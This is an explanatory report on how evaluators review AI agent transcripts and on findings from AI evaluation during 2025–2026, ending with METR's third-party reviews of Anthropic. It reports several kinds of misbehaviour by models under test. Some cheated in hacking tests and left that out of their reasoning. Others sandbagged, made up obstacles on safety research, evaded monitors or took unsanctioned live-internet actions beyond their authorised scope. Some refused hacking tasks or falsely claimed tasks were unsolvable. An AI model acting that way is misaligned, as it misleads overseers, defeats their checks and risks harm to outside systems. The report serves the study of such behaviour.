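*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, by the American institute CAISI, explains that CAISI had tested too many models on too many benchmarks to review the transcripts manually, so it had language models look for cheating. AISI and Meridian Labs, a software group, built Inspect Scout, a general tool for this kind of work. CAISI helped to shape the tool, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

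Scout runs scanners, which are small programs that each look for one pattern. Some only match text, such as the error message "command not found", which suggests that the test environment lacks a tool the agent needs. Others send the transcript to a language model with a question about it. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, evaluation awareness and calls to missing tools. Scout also reads logs from other software, including the coding agent Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. Transluce, a research group, has a similar tool called Docent, which has found software packages missing from a test environment.

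Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, show how to build a scanner. After their agents did unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges, they read some of the failed runs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". The researchers first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (the agent never attempts the task).

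In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers rewrote its prompt. They also recommend asking a scanner to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and to cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Long transcripts need to be split up because language models tend to overlook material in the middle.

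### Checking the scanner

A scanner is another AI grader, so evaluators have to compare its labels with human labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend a sample that covers every category and includes transcripts the scanner did not flag, since evaluators cannot otherwise estimate how much the scanner misses. The people who label the sample should not see the scanner's labels.

In the refusal example, the scanner gave the same label as a human researcher for 99% of the sample, but only one person did the labelling. The researchers also noticed in the sample that some agents gave up by claiming the task was unsolvable. They added this to the scanner's definition of indirect refusal and checked the new version against the same sample. A fresh sample would have been a better check, for the same reason that evaluators keep tuning tasks separate from test tasks.

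Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains sabotage, and a scanner catches 99% of the real cases but also flags 1% of the innocent transcripts. In 100,000 transcripts it will flag 99 real cases and 999 innocent ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

A second check can remove many of these errors. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Opus 5 checked coding agents in real use for behaviour such as overselling success. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every case that Opus 5 had called severe. It had to write the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. This reduces false alarms, but it can't recover cases that the first model missed.

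### Following a run of 13 million tokens

Separate findings about refusals or errors don't explain how a long run unfolded. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that puts a whole run on one timeline. Some layers show recorded facts, such as token use, messages from a human operator, and the launch of sub-agents to which the main agent delegates work. Other layers show labels from a language model, such as "debugging" or "writing up". Readers can go from any label to the part of the transcript it is based on.

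The researchers tried Transect on an agent that used Claude Opus 4.7 to write a machine-learning paper. The agent launched 79 sub-agents and generated almost 13 million tokens, about three quarters of them for writing and reviewing the manuscript. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". Of the paper's 46 references, 18 had no match in three online registries, compared with four of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. Someone would have to check all 18, because a missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

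Opus 4.7 also labelled the outputs. It read each one five times, and all five readings agreed for about 82% of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement does not make a label correct. A model that misunderstands "hypothesising" may do so in every reading, and because the same model was both agent and labeller, the two may have shared blind spots. Each output also got only one main label, which would hide an idea that came up during debugging. The two "hypothesising" labels are therefore weak evidence that the agent had few ideas. The token counts are firmer evidence of how much work it produced, although dividing them between activities still depends on the labels.

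### Cheating in AISI's hacking tests

The most common reason to read transcripts is to look for reward hacking. METR wrote in June 2025 that recent frontier models were doing this on its tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat. AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the scope of the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

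AISI studied capture-the-flag tests, in which models have to hack, but only within limits. None of the prompts encouraged cheating. Common attempts to cheat included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the test software for the answer. The Decoder gives the rates for five models.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
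| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11–17%, which includes the rates for the other two OpenAI models. The true interval is wider because runs of the same task are not independent. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods matter more. If so, developers may be able to reduce cheating without making their models less capable, though AISI notes that the problem has lasted for more than a year.

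AISI used a language model to count cheating attempts. It revised the model several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples to estimate how many attempts it missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if few false alarms remain. The rates include attempts that didn't lead to an undeserved pass. AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in the published figures, though they could have missed some.

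Asking the models about cheating was not a reliable check. They did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable because it often didn't mention the cheating. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Evaluators therefore need a record of the model's actions as well as its explanations.

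### How to score a run in which the model cheated

Discounting reward hacking roughly halved METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon. METR (2026) later detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of harness, and its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
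|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, solves it honestly once, fails once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 83% if cheating counts as success.

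Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can underestimate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for finding a leaked answer, which would not help with real work. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, but evaluators may not have time to do that before a release.

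METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate partly reflects how the test is worded.

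METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had found and reported it. This suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A low rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret because a model that hides its cheating well would produce the same result as one that has stopped cheating.

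### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. The clues can be simple. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, revealed a folder called "benchmark". Other clues are harder to remove. Despite countermeasures, an open-source agent in one of AISI's sandboxes identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

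Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. Forkast reported that the rate in Apollo Research's tests was 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

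AISI reported the highest figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These numbers come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. A lower rate could also mean that a model recognises tests as often as before but writes about it less.

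The 96% figure would be more informative with a rate for ordinary use. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would barely distinguish the two. A model that behaved well whenever it was suspicious would then behave well most of the time. If it suspected a test in only 5% of real tasks, its good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to its behaviour in the other 95%. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. OpenAI found that by the end of one training run, a model's reasoning about graders and tests was so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

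To learn whether awareness of being tested changes what a model does, researchers have to alter that awareness and observe the effect. Counting such remarks can't show this. Hobbhahn reports that removing the awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. This is stronger evidence, although removing awareness may also alter the model in other ways. If the effect is general, tests that a model recognises will underestimate how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

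Apollo has drawn similar conclusions about its own work. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card, quoted by Ivanov in a forum post, Apollo could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was aware of being tested. Transformer reported that Apollo also saw limited value in its tests of Astra. Awareness is less of a problem for capability tests, because a model that knows it is being tested still has to solve the task. It affects the results only if the model deliberately underperforms.

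UK AISI is trying to make its tests harder for models to recognise. It worked to make them more realistic when it examined whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. Realistic tests can make models less aware that they are being tested, but evaluators would still have to measure that awareness from what a model writes, and a model may notice the test without mentioning it.

### Deliberate underperformance

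In 2025, Apollo Research found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) to avoid losing capabilities that would help it reach a long-term goal.

According to OpenAI, Apollo later gave GPT-5.5 a similar reason to underperform: a high score might lead the model's developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. It still scored 100% on both versions of a question set and 99.6% on another sandbagging task. But it showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment evaluation in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of otherwise similar control samples.

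The contrast suggests that the model recognized the test because of the threat. Many of the samples showed no such signs, and since the model answered every question correctly on two of the tasks, it did not sandbag on those samples either. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out awareness that the model didn't write down, or show what GPT-5.5 would do if it found convincing evidence of a real threat during ordinary work.

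*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a different kind of underperformance in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI staff had seen the model drop working solutions and make up obstacles, so they gave it matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well on both.

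Because the tasks were matched, difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The model's performance depended on the tasks' stated purpose. Underperformance was correlated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour), but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. It said that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as training models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

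This is better evidence about behaviour outside tests than Apollo's result, because staff first noticed the problem in their own work. The size of the gap may still differ on other tasks. This finding also shows that a good result on one sandbagging test implies little about another. Apollo looked for a model protecting its capabilities, and a model could pass that test every time while doing poor work on research it objected to.

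Evaluators could respond by improving how they monitor written reasoning, but OpenAI expects such monitoring to become harder. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when researchers instructed it to. Evaluators could still compare matched tasks when they can't trust a model's reasoning, because that method doesn't depend on what the model writes.

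### Tests that affected real systems

In 2026, several evaluators and developers discovered that models under test had acted on real systems outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case that AISI discovered on 28 July in its own cyber tests. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

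AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it. In other cases, models had access by mistake. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, had meant to isolate a set of hacking challenges from the internet but had misconfigured them. Anthropic traced four incidents to a misconfiguration in tests built by one partner. In both sets of tests, the models had been told they had no internet access.

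The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. These cases raise a second worry, that a model may see no harm in attacking its surroundings if it believes they are simulated. In one of Irregular's tests, a model apparently mistook a real website for part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. AISI could not be certain what its agents believed. Telling a model it is in a simulation doesn't contain it, and may make it more reckless if the containment fails.

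The incidents provide evidence about real actions, which simulated tests can't, but they don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The models ran without some of the safeguards that public products have, and they were instructed to hack. AISI's 10 runs also weren't independent, because some agents used what others had left behind. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

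### Changes to test practice

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding controls to its cyber ranges to restrict what agents can reach, which its other evaluations already had. This makes tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. Evaluators could recover some realism by putting copies of common tools inside the sandbox.

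Isolation needs checking as well as planning, because the tests that Irregular and Anthropic's partner ran were supposed to be offline. Evaluators could do a simple check before each run by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what it could do. AISI published an update on its security changes on 1 October. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside tests, including their scope, isolation and the passwords or other credentials a model can reach.

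AISI is also adding real-time monitoring that will be able to block actions during a test. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring raised an alert. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. False alarms will be a problem for the new monitoring too. If a monitor blocks one in 1,000 harmless steps, a run of 500 harmless steps has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful interruption. Evaluators may therefore want to block only the most serious actions automatically and have a person review the rest. OpenAI's review also covers stop conditions, which are rules agreed beforehand for ending a test.

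In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. It now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. This won't be enough by itself, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

Disclosure has been fairly quick but uneven. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July. AISI discovered its own on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI published an account of both the next day and promised clearer rules for notification. AISI informed the affected parties, published a technical report and said it would work with METR on an independent review.

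Evaluators have also started searching old transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed. AISI is auditing its past tests. Anthropic first searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is useful, but four cases are a small test, because a scanner that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four 41% of the time.

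The incidents have also led to new tests of propensity. After a separate incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In AISI's September simulations, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

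Both results can be correct, because the two organisations tested different situations. OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid the kind of behaviour OpenAI had already seen, and a test based on that incident would then show the most improvement. Astra's greater awareness of tests makes the 0% harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain AISI's result, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test should have looked safer in AISI's simulations too.

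## Reviews by outsiders with access inside the companies

OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was covertly underperforming when they used it for their own research, where no outside tester could have seen it. AI companies hold a lot of evidence like this, including scores for unreleased models, records of agents at work and the opinions of researchers who use the models every day. Since 2025, a few third-party evaluators have gained access to some of this evidence and now review a developer's whole argument that its models are safe.

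### From testing a model to reviewing a company

METR took an early step toward this kind of review when it evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. A tester who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning traces, which helped it conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the scores weren't misleading, though METR had to trust that the answers were accurate.

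Some dangers can also arise before a company releases a model. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers often use new models in their own research first. CSET considers existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring how far AI has automated that research. Testing a model also cannot establish whether the company monitors its agents properly, because that depends on what the company does.

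METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a shift from assessing single models to assessing whole companies. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR had access to internal models at all four companies, and one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors Anthropic's agents, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

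METR used to reject the title of auditor. In May 2024 its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. She described its work on those models as informal pilots and research, and said its priority was developing the science of evaluation for others to use. METR now reads internal documents, interviews staff and publishes a verdict on a company's claims, which is much of what an auditor does. Unlike a financial auditor, however, it has no equivalent of accounting standards to check against and no legal right to see a company's records.

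### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic publishes long risk reports setting out its case for how much danger its current models pose. METR published three reviews of sections of these reports in 2026. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low but found serious faults in Anthropic's case.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | The February report and some non-public material | The evidence didn't establish the conclusion |
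| October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the August report | Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk |
| November, on automated research | The internal August report, company data and staff interviews | Anthropic may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey revealed little about the risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone, but it agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6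 couldn't do this kind of research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

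An argument that relies on limited capability gets weaker with every new model. The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose someone starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and the methods always give a "low" result when that is true. If they also give that result in half the cases where the risk is higher, a "low" result should raise the person's confidence to 89%. If they give it in nine out of ten such cases, confidence should rise only to 82%, so the result would be almost worthless as evidence.

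Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they had only Anthropic's internal risk report to go on. Reading an unredacted document is about the easiest kind of inside access to arrange, but it still changed their opinion, because examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

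METR had much deeper access for its third review because it was also investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps to build its successors, each new model may arrive sooner, leaving less time to test it. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's review of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was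 developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is a broader claim than METR's, because many parts of research are not well specified.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but leaves out other important sources of error, including the choice of models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities,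 or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence that it couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement. METR said that a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one wouldn't be surprising. This range expresses the team's judgement and didn't come from a statistical calculation, although Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

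The scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration in progress more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. METR placed the unreleased models on the timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees could use them. It neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself, so this part of the estimate relies on scores that Anthropic supplied.

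### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

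The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

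A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, gives a rough calculation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If c is the growth rate of compute and m the growth rate due to algorithms, total progress is c + m. To double the total without speeding up compute, the growth rate due to algorithms has to rise to m′, where:

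c + m′ = 2 × (c + m), so m′ / m = 2 + c / m

If algorithms used to contribute as much as compute, they must now improve three times as fast as they did before. If they contributed twice as much, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI doesn't give them more of it. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each, so labour has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about 10.

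The match with the Slack polls is interesting but weak evidence. Cotra considers a much higher or lower figure plausible, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's 2025 randomised trial had found that developers can believe AI has made them faster when it has slowed them down.

### From the estimate to Anthropic's threshold

The number 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

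In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

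No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even the later and more thorough AECI estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside repetition especially useful for borderline results like this one. Anthropic's usual tests were also less helpful than before because its best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated, according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

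METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true, since the threshold is an early warning that a company should reach before the danger becomes serious.

Cotra went further and concluded, from METR's public report, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The best reason to doubt this is the baseline. Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledged may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If an earlier sustained rate was 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would count as only about 1.6. But a company can also meet the rule by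 expecting such progress, even if measurements haven't reached 2.

At the start of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore accepted the conclusion that METR's work supported without conceding that it should have done so in August.

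The order of events suggests that the review influenced the decision but doesn't prove it. Anthropic was close to declaring the threshold met before METR published. But Anthropic had to read METR's report to redact it, so even the earlier filing may reflect METR's work.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic was entitled to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR to disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. A table in the assessment describes in general terms what METR could and couldn't discuss.

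These disclosures let readers compare one review with another. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, although it could have vetoed the whole document. In the pilot with four companies, METR said that none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Without such statements, readers could not tell that the November assessment depends far more on hidden evidence. They can examine the reasoning behind the factor of 1.9, but they have to trust METR on the 80% figure.

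Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers speed up. This is a serious argument, because publishing the details might worsen the problem METR was investigating. But the details are also commercially valuable, so Anthropic benefits from withholding them. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged both the commercial motive and that withholding the details makes METR's work harder to check.

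One way to reduce the conflict is to show the full evidence to a trusted public body. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons' business and technology committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators would still need experts to interpret the report, who would have to keep it secret.

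Cotra had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy a safety method and see whether it worked for them, and scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate. It would also be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because other experts could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence. Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to prove or disprove.

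A company can also limit a review by changing its scope. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic has published its own compute allocation figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and says it wants embedded evaluators to monitor such measures, but for now the public has only the company's account.

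### Proposed levels of access and assurance

Phrases such as "deep access" are vague, and two groups of researchers have proposed scales to replace them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that an evaluator may lack: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then define three levels:

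- **AL1:** the evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs (black-box access), and gets minimal information about it.
- **AL2:** the evaluator gets partial access to the model's workings (grey-box access) and substantial information.
- **AL3:** the evaluator gets full access to the model's workings (white-box access) and comprehensive information.

With more access, reviewers should miss fewer dangerous abilities. More access also creates security problems and takes up the company's staff time, though Charnock and colleagues think technical measures and safeguards from other industries can probably deal with these problems. They believe their access levels match the different standards of "appropriate access" in the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't define the term.

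METR's work at Anthropic doesn't fit any one access level. In the acceleration assessment, METR's access to information was near the top of the scale, but its access to models was below the bottom because it never used the unreleased ones. That was reasonable for assessing the company's rate of progress, but it would be a poor arrangement for finding out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

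*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

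Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Investors, for example, rely on an auditor who has seen a company's invoices and reports whether its accounts are fair, rather than expecting the company to publish every invoice. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI needs something similar, because publication can't provide enough scrutiny when many of the relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret.

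This emphasis differs from Cotra's, and the disagreement is partly about timing. Accountants can summarise their findings in a standard opinion because they have agreed rules on what counts as fair accounts. No such rules exist yet for judging whether a company could lose control of its AI, so an auditor's opinion is worth much less without the evidence behind it.

Current reviews are also a long way from AAL-4. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, but said its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Evaluators have gained more access since then, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests in 2026, and a company with something to hide would decline the requests most likely to reveal it.

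### Money, access and independence

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

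OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, but it received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Several other developers have also given METR access and tokens. The access is probably a bigger threat to its independence than the tokens, because METR can raise money elsewhere but can't get Anthropic's internal data from anyone else. METR itself noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

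Job prospects also create a conflict of interest, because AI companies often want to hire the people best qualified to review them. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic during or before the project, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That was a sensible precaution, but if evaluators often go on to work for developers, they may avoid offending potential employers long before they receive an offer.

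Other industries have had worse trouble when the company under review chose and paid its reviewer. Supporters of pooled funding want developers to pay into a shared fund. An independent body would use the fund to pay evaluators and would decide which companies they review. A developer then couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

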